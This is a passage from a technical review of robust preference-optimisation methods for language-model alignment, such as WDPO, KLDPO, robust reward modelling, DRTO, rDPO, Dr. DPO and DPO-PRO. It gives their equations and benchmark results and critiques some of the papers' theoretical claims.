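Sahu and Wells added a test that comes closer to a change of population. They built training pairs from HelpSteer2 prompts and ArmoRM scores in the same way, but evaluated the policies on HH-RLHF, which has human labels. A policy wins on a pair if, relative to the reference policy, it has raised the probability of the human-preferred response by a larger factor than that of the rejected one. The table gives the win percentages.

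| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 72.9 ± 1.4 |
| WDPO | 73.5 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 |
| KLDPO | 74.1 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 1.4 |
| REBEL | 73.8 ± 1.5 | 75.0 ± 1.4 |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1 ± 1.4 | 76.9 ± 1.2 |
| KL REBEL | 76.4 ± 1.3 | 77.3 ± 1.1 |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 1.1 |

Here the prompts, the responses and the source of the labels all change, which is the kind of joint shift these methods are meant for. WDPO gains about 1.4 points over DPO and KLDPO gains 2.0 to 2.5, but both gains are small compared with the reported uncertainty. Chi-squared REBEL leads DPO by about 5 points, about 2 of which come from switching to plain REBEL, without any robustness. Plain REBEL is slightly behind KLDPO for both models, which contradicts Sahu and Wells's statement that every REBEL variant beats every DPO variant.

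The test scores each policy on existing responses, so it measures how well the implicit score agrees with human choices, not whether people prefer what the policy writes. Measuring that preference would require people from a population other than the annotators to compare the trained models' own answers.

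## Robustness to new prompts: worst-case weights in reward modelling, policy training and DPO

Mandal and colleagues aim to keep a model's performance from dropping when the prompts change, for example when a model trained mainly on everyday chat faces questions about mathematics or code. Their approach covers DPO, as WDPO and KLDPO do, and also the two stages of RLHF, reward modelling and policy training. In all three, the trainer gives more weight to the examples in a batch on which the model does worst. They mostly use total variation to measure how far the weights move, and the worst case under this measure shifts weight from the examples with the lowest losses to the one with the highest.

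### Reweighting a batch of pairs

To fit a robust reward model, the trainer repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ labelled pairs and compute the loss of each, $\ell_i = -\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_w)-r(x_i,y_l)\big)$.
2. Find the weights that solve
$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_i\ge 0,\;\; \sum_i q_i = 1,\;\; \tfrac12\sum_i\Big|q_i-\frac1n\Big|\le\rho.$$
3. Multiply each pair's gradient by its weight and add the results.
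4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the reward model's parameters.

Robust DPO follows the same steps with the implicit score $g$ in place of the reward, and updates the policy instead of a reward model.

Only the second step has to be added to an existing pipeline. Mandal and colleagues added it to TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, and solved it with a general optimisation package, although sorting the losses would be enough. In reward modelling, each GPU processed batches of 16 pairs, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.0625. At a radius of 0.2, the three pairs with the lowest losses drop to zero weight, the fourth-lowest loses a fifth of its weight, and the pair with the highest loss rises to 0.2625, about four times its original weight. At a radius of 1, the pair with the highest loss has all the weight.

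Worst-case weighting also increases the weight of pairs with wrong labels. Wu and colleagues found that this kind of robust DPO did worse than plain DPO when every training ranking put the wrong response first.

### Reweighting prompts during reinforcement learning

For policy training, the trainer draws a batch of prompts and samples a response to each from the current policy. Each prompt then has a value, the reward minus the penalty for leaving the reference policy:

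$$v_i = \hat r(x_i,y_i) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}.$$

The adversary chooses the weights that make $\sum_i q_i v_i$ as low as possible, so the prompts with the lowest values count most. The policy's parameters then move by a reweighted natural policy gradient step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{\dagger} \sum_i q_i \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[v(x_i,y)], \qquad G = \sum_i q_i\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x_i)^\top\big].$$

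The weighted Fisher information matrix $G$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters alters the policy's output probabilities. Multiplying by its pseudo-inverse $G^\dagger$ shortens the step in directions that strongly change these probabilities.

$G$ is far too large to compute for a language model, so in their experiments Mandal and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that clips each update to keep token probabilities from changing too fast. Applying the weights to the rewards and advantages worked slightly better than applying them to the policy loss. The theory for the natural gradient doesn't cover PPO or either way of applying the weights. Sahu and Wells also object that PPO depends on heuristics such as clipping and is sensitive to their implementation.

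The weights also depend on comparing rewards across prompts, which preference data can't justify. Subtracting 5 from the reward of every response to one prompt changes no preferences, but it makes the policy appear to do badly on that prompt, so the prompt's weight may rise even if the policy's response is already excellent. The method in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) works within each prompt instead. It samples several responses, reshapes their rewards, and normalises them within that group before the update.

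### Why a batch underestimates the worst case

An adversary who sees only one batch can't put weight on high-loss examples elsewhere in the dataset. Suppose each of the four losses in the earlier example (0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0) applies to a quarter of a large dataset. At a radius of 0.25, the true worst-case loss is again 1.30. A batch of one leaves nothing to reweight, so the worst-case loss averaged over such batches is the plain mean, 0.85. This average rises to 1.03 for batches of two, 1.18 for four and 1.29 for sixteen. It can't exceed 1.30, because averaging the adversary's weights over all possible batches gives a distribution that also lies within the radius.

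Mandal and colleagues state that if no loss exceeds $M$ in size, this bias is at most

$$3M(1+2\rho)\sqrt{\frac{4+\log n}{n}}.$$

For total variation, the bound is wrong in general. Suppose one pair in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At a radius of 0.2, the true worst case is 0.2. A batch of 10,000 contains such a pair only 1% of the time, so its worst case averages about 0.002. The bias is therefore about 0.198, which exceeds the formula's limit of 0.153. The proof wrongly bounds the root-mean-square of the adversary's reweighting by its average, although a root-mean-square is never smaller than the average. A chi-squared set limits the root-mean-square directly, which is why the original argument by Levy and colleagues (2020) works there. With total variation, the bias still shrinks as batches grow, but at a rate that depends on how common the worst pairs are.

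The convergence results for reward modelling and DPO depend on this bound. They assume a linear reward or a log-linear policy, with features and parameters of bounded norm. Bringing the expected robust loss within about $\varepsilon$ of the best possible takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples each, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples. The results should hold for chi-squared sets, but for total variation they need a further assumption about rare pairs.

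The stated result for policy training is that it takes only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, with batches of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. This requires bounded rewards, a current policy that gives reasonable probability to whatever the best policy would write, and a matrix $G$ with no eigenvalue near zero. It also requires every prompt in the batch to keep a weight of at least $q_{\min}$, but the total-variation adversary sets some weights to zero as soon as $\rho$ reaches $1/n$. More seriously, the batch-size requirement is impossible to meet once $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The required batch size grows with $1/q_{\min}^2$, and $q_{\min}$ is at most $1/n$ because the weights sum to one, so the batch size $n$ would have to exceed a multiple of $n^2$.

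### Results for reward models

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models based on Gemma-2B-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct on 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference datasets. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The Gemma figures are averages of five runs, and the Mistral figures come from a single run.

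| Base model and radius | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, standard | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| Gemma, 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| Gemma, 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemma, 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| Gemma, 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| Mistral, standard | 97.5 | 61.4 | 86.8 | 71.5 | 79.3 |
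| Mistral, 0.1 | 97.5 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 66.0 | 77.6 |
| Mistral, 0.2 | 97.5 | 56.1 | 86.9 | 74.6 | 78.8 |
| Mistral, 0.4 | 90.8 | 46.3 | 83.4 | 56.0 | 69.1 |

At a radius of 0.2, reasoning improves by 4.6 points for Gemma and 3.1 for Mistral, but both models get worse on hard chat, which includes pairs written to mislead a judge. Gemma's average rises by 0.6 points, about the size of its standard error, and Mistral's falls. Larger radii lower the scores substantially, and results vary widely between runs. One Gemma run at a radius of 0.4 averaged 74.6, above every figure for Gemma in the table, but the mean of five runs was 61.0.

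The reasoning gain comes almost entirely from a mathematics subset that makes up half of the reasoning score. In one set of Gemma runs, accuracy on this subset rose from 47.7% to 61.7% at a radius of 0.2, while the average over six programming languages rose by about one point. The gain also depends on the training data. When Mandal and colleagues left out the HH-RLHF portion of Unified-Feedback, the standard model scored 56.6% on mathematics and the robust one 55.9%. They write that they don't know why robust training should help with reasoning, and these results suggest it may not help reliably.

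They also tested the reward models on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. With the full training data, a radius of 0.2 changed each score by less than a point. Without HH-RLHF in the training data, two runs of the standard model scored 75.8 and 73.6 on MT-Bench, so chance can produce differences larger than most of the reported gains.

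### Results for trained policies

The PPO experiments used only 5,000 training examples. For RewardBench, Mandal and colleagues counted a policy as correct when it gave the better response a higher probability. In a single Gemma run, robust PPO at a radius of 0.1 raised average accuracy from 48.7% to 52.3% and reasoning accuracy from 45.9% to 55.9%. The reasoning gain again came entirely from mathematics, which rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy fell in all six programming languages. Both mathematics scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because of response length. Every extra token lowers a response's probability, so a long correct solution tends to get a lower probability than a short wrong one.

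On HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, the same radius raised Gemma's scores by 1.2 and 1.7 points, and the other radii made little difference. The Mistral gains were far larger (from 42.1 to 57.4 on HHH-Alignment), probably because the standard PPO run had failed, as it scored below 50 on all three datasets.

DPO gives the most consistent results.

| Radius | Gemma, Unified-Feedback | Gemma, HHH-Alignment | Gemma, MT-Bench | Mistral, Unified-Feedback | Mistral, HHH-Alignment | Mistral, MT-Bench |
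|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 | 71.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 |
| 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Mistral gains up to about five points on both new datasets. But scores also rise on Unified-Feedback, the training distribution, so the gains may reflect better training in general, as with WDPO and KLDPO. With eight pairs per GPU, a radius of 0.8 gives the hardest pair 92.5% of the weight, so the policy learns almost entirely from hard pairs.

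### A controlled change of prompts

HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench differ from the training data in their responses and standards of judgement as well as their prompts. *TPO* includes a cleaner test of prompt shift, which replaces words in the test prompts with synonyms. Its own defence against prompt shift is to perturb the prompts rather than reweight examples. For each pair, the trainer keeps the two responses fixed and moves the prompt's embedding in the direction that raises the loss, with a penalty for distance. It then updates the policy on the result.

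On Qwen2.5-0.5B, synonyms in the prompts lowered DPO's accuracy from 86.9% to 83.2%. With only its prompt defence active, TPO fell from 85.9% to 84.7%. WDPO did slightly better on the altered prompts, at 85.1%, and the full TPO method reached 85.5%. On Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO and DPO both scored 87.8%. Synonyms have similar embeddings, so the test suits methods that perturb embeddings, and substituting them is a much milder change than moving from chat to mathematics. Nobody has run total-variation DPO on this test.

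### Reweighting parts of a response

A long solution may contain one bad step among many good ones, so *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies worst-case weights to spans of tokens. Its method, DRTO, builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), a version of PPO that rewards each token according to how much more likely it is under a DPO-trained model than under the reference policy.

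Let $u_h$ be the ratio of the new policy's probability of token $h$ to the old one's, and $A_h$ its advantage, an estimate of how much better the token turned out than expected. Each token has the usual PPO loss,

$$\ell_h = -\min\big(u_h A_h,\; \mathrm{clip}(u_h,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_h\big).$$

The trainer cuts each response at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%, with at least 16 tokens per span and at most eight spans. If response $i$ has $S_i$ spans, each span starts with weight $1/(nS_i)$, so long responses don't count for more than short ones. With $L_{is}$ for the mean token loss in span $s$, the KL version uses the weights

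$$q_{is} \propto \frac{1}{nS_i}\,e^{L_{is}/\tau},$$

and chooses the temperature $\tau$ for each batch to match the radius. The chi-squared version minimises $\bar L + \sqrt{\rho\,(\operatorname{Var}(L)+\delta)}$, where $\delta$ is a small constant for numerical stability.

Suppose one response has two equally long spans with losses 0.5 and −0.5, and another has a single span with loss 0. Both responses have a mean loss of 0, so an adversary that reweights whole responses cannot change the average loss. A chi-squared adversary that reweights spans, with the radius of 0.1 that Jin and colleagues used, raises the weight of the worst span from 0.25 to 0.36 and lowers that of the best from 0.25 to 0.14.

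A PPO loss doesn't measure error in the way a DPO loss does. Right after sampling, $u_h$ is 1 and the loss is minus the advantage. The adversary therefore gives more weight to spans that turned out worse than expected, and training shifts from reinforcing good text towards suppressing bad text. The adversary can only reweight what the policy wrote for the training prompts, so whether this helps with other prompts has to be tested.

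Jin and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 samples from OpenMathInstruct. They tested it on GSM8K (school arithmetic), on the same problems with a step-by-step instruction and in Spanish, on MATH-500 (competition problems), and on GPQA (graduate-level science). DAPO and FlowRL are reinforcement-learning methods from 2025.

| Method | GSM8K | Step-by-step | Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
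| RTO | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| PPO | 73.2 | 75.2 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 73.9 | 76.4 | 66.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| DAPO | 78.0 | 76.8 | 64.0 | 19.4 | 25.3 |
| FlowRL | 75.9 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 78.7 | 79.5 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 27.3 |
| DRTO, KL | 77.3 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 18.8 | 26.3 |

Both DRTO versions match or beat RTO on all of these tests. But the largest gain is on GSM8K, which Jin and colleagues describe as closest to the training data, and the gains are only 0.8 and 1.6 points when the language changes. When they trained on GSM8K itself, RTO scored 80.2% and the robust versions scored 79.8% and 80.1%, so the method has no general advantage on familiar problems.

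The comparison with RTO isn't quite fair. The DRTO runs collected 512 responses per round and RTO only 256, and RTO's penalty for leaving the reference policy was twice as high. Each result also comes from a single training run. In an ablation that used whole responses instead of spans, the chi-squared version still scored 77.7% on GSM8K but only 18.6% on MATH-500, so the division into spans explains most of its gain on competition problems but little on arithmetic. For the KL version, spans made almost no difference on either benchmark.

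For coding, they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 prompts and tested it on writing short programs (HumanEval and MBPP) and solving competitive programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.8 | 69.4 | 40.5 |
| RTO | 87.8 | 60.6 | 37.8 |
| DAPO | 86.0 | 62.6 | 40.9 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 88.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| DRTO, KL | 85.4 | 70.2 | 40.5 |

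DRTO's lead of 8 to 10 points over RTO on MBPP mostly reflects RTO's poor result there, since supervised fine-tuning does about as well as DRTO on both MBPP and LiveCodeBench. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, the chi-squared version of DRTO solved one more problem than RTO, and the KL version solved four fewer. In the mathematics experiments, the DRTO versions took 16–17% longer to train than RTO, while DAPO took 3.6 times as long as RTO.

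## Robustness to wrong or uncertain labels on pairs

Worst-case weights make a policy learn most from the pairs it gets wrong, which harms training when those pairs are mislabelled. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies in which 20–40% of preference labels, from either people or language models, were incorrect or ambiguous. One of these studies found that a 10% rise in the noise rate could cut DPO's win rate by 30%.

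The simplest model assumes that each label is flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon < 1/2$. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A to response B and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Then $0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 68\%$ of the recorded labels favour A. With many labels, DPO learns a score gap of $\log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75$ instead of the $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ it would learn without flips. Random flips therefore shrink the gap but don't reverse it.

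But most real pairs have only one label, and a large model can memorise wrong labels. The damage then depends on how long training runs, so Im and Li's *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* analyses training that stops after a finite number of steps. Most earlier theory assumes convergence.

### Label smoothing and an unbiased correction

Let $m = g(x,y_w) - g(x,y_l)$ be the score gap of a pair and $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ its DPO loss. If the label were flipped, the loss would be $\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + m$.

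Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, proposed in 2023, mixes the two losses in the proportions of the flip rate. This is label smoothing, an older technique from image classification. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second loss instead of adding it, and call the result rDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m) = \ell(m) + \varepsilon m,$$
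$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

Although cDPO and rDPO share a purpose, cDPO penalises a wide gap and rDPO rewards one. The rDPO loss is unbiased because its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on the correct label. In the example, rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ recovers the true gap of 1.39, while cDPO shrinks the gap a second time, to 0.44.

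DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the pair's reward gap. cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this weight, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it stops widening the gap at 2.20 and shrinks any larger gap. rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.125 at the same $\varepsilon$, so it keeps widening the gap for a pair with a single label, however large the gap already is. Only similar pairs with the opposite label can counteract this. The theory avoids the problem by bounding the parameters, but a language model that can fit each pair separately needs early stopping or some other regularisation.

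Both methods need a value for $\varepsilon$. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the trainer knows it, and suggest choosing it by cross-validation in practice. A bad guess does little harm with cDPO, since any value below one half keeps the order right and the gap finite. rDPO is more sensitive. If the true rate is 0.2, a guess of 0.1 gives a gap of 0.97 and a guess of 0.3 gives 2.94. With a guess of 0.32 or above, the gap grows without limit. The labels are little help in finding the right value, because a 68–32 split could also mean that 32% of people sincerely prefer B.

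For log-linear policies, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's error shrinks at the same $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate as DPO's on clean data, with an extra factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. rDPO therefore needs about 1.6 times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

A third option is to include label flips in the likelihood and minimise $-\log[(1-\varepsilon)\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)]$. With the right $\varepsilon$, this is maximum likelihood under the correct model, and in the example it also recovers a gap of 1.39. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless reject this loss as biased because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. Its gradient also shrinks on pairs whose labels the policy confidently contradicts. *RE-PO* is a related method that uses expectation-maximisation to infer how likely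 each label is to be correct, so the labels need not all be equally reliable.

### How rDPO performed

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested rDPO on a task in which GPT-2-large continued film reviews from the IMDb dataset, given their first 20 tokens. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, with 1 for a clearly positive review. They dropped pairs with nearly equal rewards, flipped 40% of the labels in the remaining 10,000 training pairs, and trained for 1,000 steps.

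| Method | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.83 |
| rDPO | 0.99 |

rDPO recovered everything that the flips had cost, and cDPO did worse than making no correction. When they trained a reward model first and then used PPO, though, smoothing did help. The mean reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss.

This setup is close to ideal for rDPO, since the flips were random and there were no near-ties. The difference in results may also come partly from learning speed. At the start of training with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the weight on each pair is 0.5 for DPO, 0.1 for cDPO and 2.5 for rDPO, so unless the optimiser rescales its steps, rDPO learns 25 times as fast as cDPO.

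The second test used the HH-RLHF dialogues with their original labels. For Llama-2-7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 45.8% with DPO, 39.2% with cDPO and 51.2% with rDPO. The three methods ranked in the same order for GPT-2-large, with smaller differences. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four flip rates for rDPO, picked the best (0.1), and used the same value for cDPO without tuning it separately.

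### Dr. DPO and the meaning of β

rDPO needs a flip rate, and Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted a method that doesn't. They start by rereading DPO itself as distributionally robust optimisation. Instead of charging a price $\beta$ for leaving the reference policy, one can maximise the expected reward subject to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \eta$. The price that corresponds to a small radius $\eta$ is approximately

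$$\beta \approx \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]}{2\eta}},$$

so a small $\beta$ means a large radius. In the three-response example from the DPO derivation, the variance of the reward is 0.61 and the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ lies at a KL divergence of 0.323 from the reference policy. The formula gives 0.97 for that radius.

From this, Wu, Xie and colleagues conclude that DPO resists "pointwise noise", meaning poor text in the data used to fine-tune the reference policy. They degraded that data and left the preference pairs unchanged. On IMDb, with only low-quality fine-tuning text, $\beta = 0.01$ worked better than 0.1. On HH, the best $\beta$ fell as they replaced more of the good responses with rejected ones.

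The advice to lower $\beta$ when the reference policy is poor is sensible, but the argument for it involves no adversary, because the policy picks the distribution in the ball with the *highest* reward. A larger radius lets the policy move further from a bad starting point, which is a simpler explanation of both experiments. Lowering $\beta$ also didn't repair the damage when 40% of the preference labels were flipped, so the paper adds a second mechanism for wrong labels.

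### The Dr. DPO loss and the sign of its weights

Let $h_i = \log\sigma(m_i)$ be the log-likelihood of pair $i$, which is minus its DPO loss $\ell_i$. The Dr. DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{h/\beta'}\big] = -\beta'\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}.$$

Dr. DPO takes one more line of code than DPO. DPO averages the negative logs of $e^{h}$, the probability that the policy's scores give to each recorded label. At the default $\beta' = 1$, Dr. DPO instead takes the negative log of the average probability. One very unlikely label can therefore dominate DPO's loss but barely changes Dr. DPO's.

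Differentiating gives the weight of each pair:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = \sum_i w_i \nabla_\theta \ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}}{\sum_j e^{-\ell_j/\beta'}}.$$

The exponent is negative, so a pair counts for less the higher its loss. KLDPO's weights have the same form with a positive exponent. For the four pairs with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0, the Dr. DPO loss at $\beta' = 1$ is 0.66, below the mean of 0.85. A worst-case loss can never be below the mean, because the adversary always has the option of leaving the data unchanged. Dr. DPO instead solves

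$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr}} = \min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + \beta'\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\big\},$$

which selects the nearby distribution that suits the policy best. This is the optimistic choice that robust statistics uses against outliers.

Wu, Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as optimising against the worst case. Their objective maximises the log-likelihood over distributions, whereas DRO maximises the loss. The same sign error affects their theorem that the policy's loss on any distribution in the set is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes with enough data. The dataset is in the set, and in the example its mean loss of 0.85 exceeds the supposed bound of 0.66.

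The table shows how much each of the four pairs contributes to the total gradient weight, after multiplying by the weight that the logistic loss already applies.

| Method | Loss 0.2 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0.8 | Loss 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9% | 17% | 29% | 45% |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 5% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 13% | 19% | 28% | 41% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 20% | 30% | 34% | 16% |
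| KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | 3% | 6% | 15% | 77% |

If the last pair is mislabelled, only Dr. DPO removes most of its influence. cDPO increases the pair's share of the total weight, because smoothing subtracts the same amount from every weight and the smaller weights lose proportionally more.

At $\beta' = 1$, a pair's weight is proportional to $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, as in the Mallows-RMJ loss for a list of two. The two methods therefore update the policy in nearly the same direction within a batch, although one comes from robust optimisation and the other from a model of how people rank.

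### Results with flipped pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues randomly flipped between 0 and 40% of the labels in the roughly 170,000 HH dialogues, then trained Pythia-2.8B on them for one epoch. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the human-preferred response gets the higher implicit score. The win rate is how often GPT-4 judged the model's response better than the dataset's chosen response.

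| Measure | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no flips | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| Accuracy, 10% flipped | 62.3 | 62.7 | 65.4 |
| Accuracy, 20% flipped | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| Accuracy, 30% flipped | 58.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| Accuracy, 40% flipped | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Win rate, no flips | 54.4 | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| Win rate, 40% flipped | 49.0 | 53.5 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO scored highest throughout. cDPO was level with DPO on accuracy (63.5 with no labels flipped and 55.3 with 40% flipped), but its win rate was about three points lower than DPO's.

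Most of Dr. DPO's accuracy advantage over DPO is present before any labels are flipped. It leads by 2.6 points on the original data and by 3.6 points with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy falls between the two conditions by 8.4 points for DPO, 7.4 for Dr. DPO and 7.3 for rDPO, so rDPO resists the added noise just as well as Dr. DPO. Wu, Xie and colleagues attribute the lead on the original data to errors already in HH. This is plausible, since rDPO also did best on that data with its flip rate set to 10%. However, a loss that stops pushing on confident pairs could equally be helping by reducing overfitting in general.

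The win rates are harder to trust. Dr. DPO's win rate rises by five points when 40% of the labels are wrong, and from 53.6 to 56.7 in a second evaluation at a higher sampling temperature. Corrupting the data shouldn't improve the answers, so either the measurement is noisy or flipping many labels has a side effect, such as milder training, that leads GPT-4 to score the answers higher.

Dr. DPO's advantage held on other data. With Llama-2-13B, its win rate was 63.7%, compared with 60.5% for rDPO, 59.1% for DPO and 53.5% for cDPO. On Reddit TL;DR summaries, it beat DPO by 71% to 47% at a moderate sampling temperature, but by only 28% to 21% at the highest temperature. When Wu, Xie and colleagues masked or replaced up to 15% of the tokens instead of flipping labels, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

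### Changing only the label probability

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), by a team at Harvard, introduces DPO-PRO, which does have an adversary but gives it very little to change. For each pair, the trainer starts from an estimate $q$ of the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. The prompts and responses stay as they are, and the adversary may replace $q$ by any probability $p$ with

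$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q).$$

This is a chi-squared ball around a coin toss. The loss is linear in $p$, so the worst case is at an edge of the ball:

$$\hat p = \begin{cases}\max\{0,\; q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if the policy favours } y_1,\\[2pt] \min\{1,\; q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if it favours } y_2.\end{cases}$$

The trainer puts $\hat p$ into the DPO loss as a soft label and takes an ordinary gradient step. This requires no inner search or approximation, and unlike KLDPO's weights, $\hat p$ doesn't depend on the other pairs in the batch.

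Let $m$ now be the score gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$. As long as $\hat p$ stays strictly between 0 and 1, the robust loss equals the soft-label DPO loss plus $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\,|m|$. DPO-PRO therefore penalises large gaps, most strongly when $q$ is close to 0.5. At $\rho = 0.1$, the optimal gap for a pair with $q = 0.8$ is 0.72, compared with 1.39 under soft-label DPO. For any pair with $q$ between 0.35 and 0.65, the adversary can move the label probability to 0.5, so the best policy gives both responses the same score.

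DPO-PRO adds no robustness when labels are binary, because at $q = 1$ or $q = 0$ the ball contains only $q$ and the method is the same as DPO. The Harvard team suggests averaging several votes, reading a probability off a language model judge, or converting reward-model scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss takes little computation, but labelling can take more work. In one of their experiments, they queried the judge ten times per pair. They also suggest smoothing binary labels first, but this brings the method back to cDPO. For example, with labels of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\rho = 0.1$, a correctly ordered pair gets the cDPO loss at a flip rate of 0.195.

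The team objects to uncertainty sets over the joint distribution of prompts, responses and preferences, like those of WDPO and KLDPO, partly because more data settles uncertainty about prompts and responses but not about preferences. The team also objects that an adversary that controls the joint distribution can put its weight on very unlikely prompts or responses. Training then optimises the policy for text it will rarely encounter.

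The point about more data is convincing for sampling error but weaker for changes after deployment, since collecting more of today's prompts does little to predict what next year's users will ask. A label-only set also may not be the less conservative of the two, because KLDPO's adversary has a single budget for the whole dataset, whereas DPO-PRO's can make every label worse at once. Wu, Qian and colleagues extend the label-only idea to full rankings.

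### DPO-PRO's results

The Harvard team fine-tuned Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model on UltraFeedback, using soft labels $q^\star$ from a reward model. They added noise by replacing $q^\star$ with $(1-\alpha)q^\star + \alpha(1-q^\star)$. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen response, first according to a reward model and then GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Reward model, $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ | GPT-4o-mini, $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=0.3$ | $\alpha=0.6$ |
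|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 29.0 |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 40.3 | 33.5 | 28.0 |

At $\alpha = 0.3$, Dr. DPO comes first and DPO second under both judges. This contradicts the paper's text, according to which DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures.

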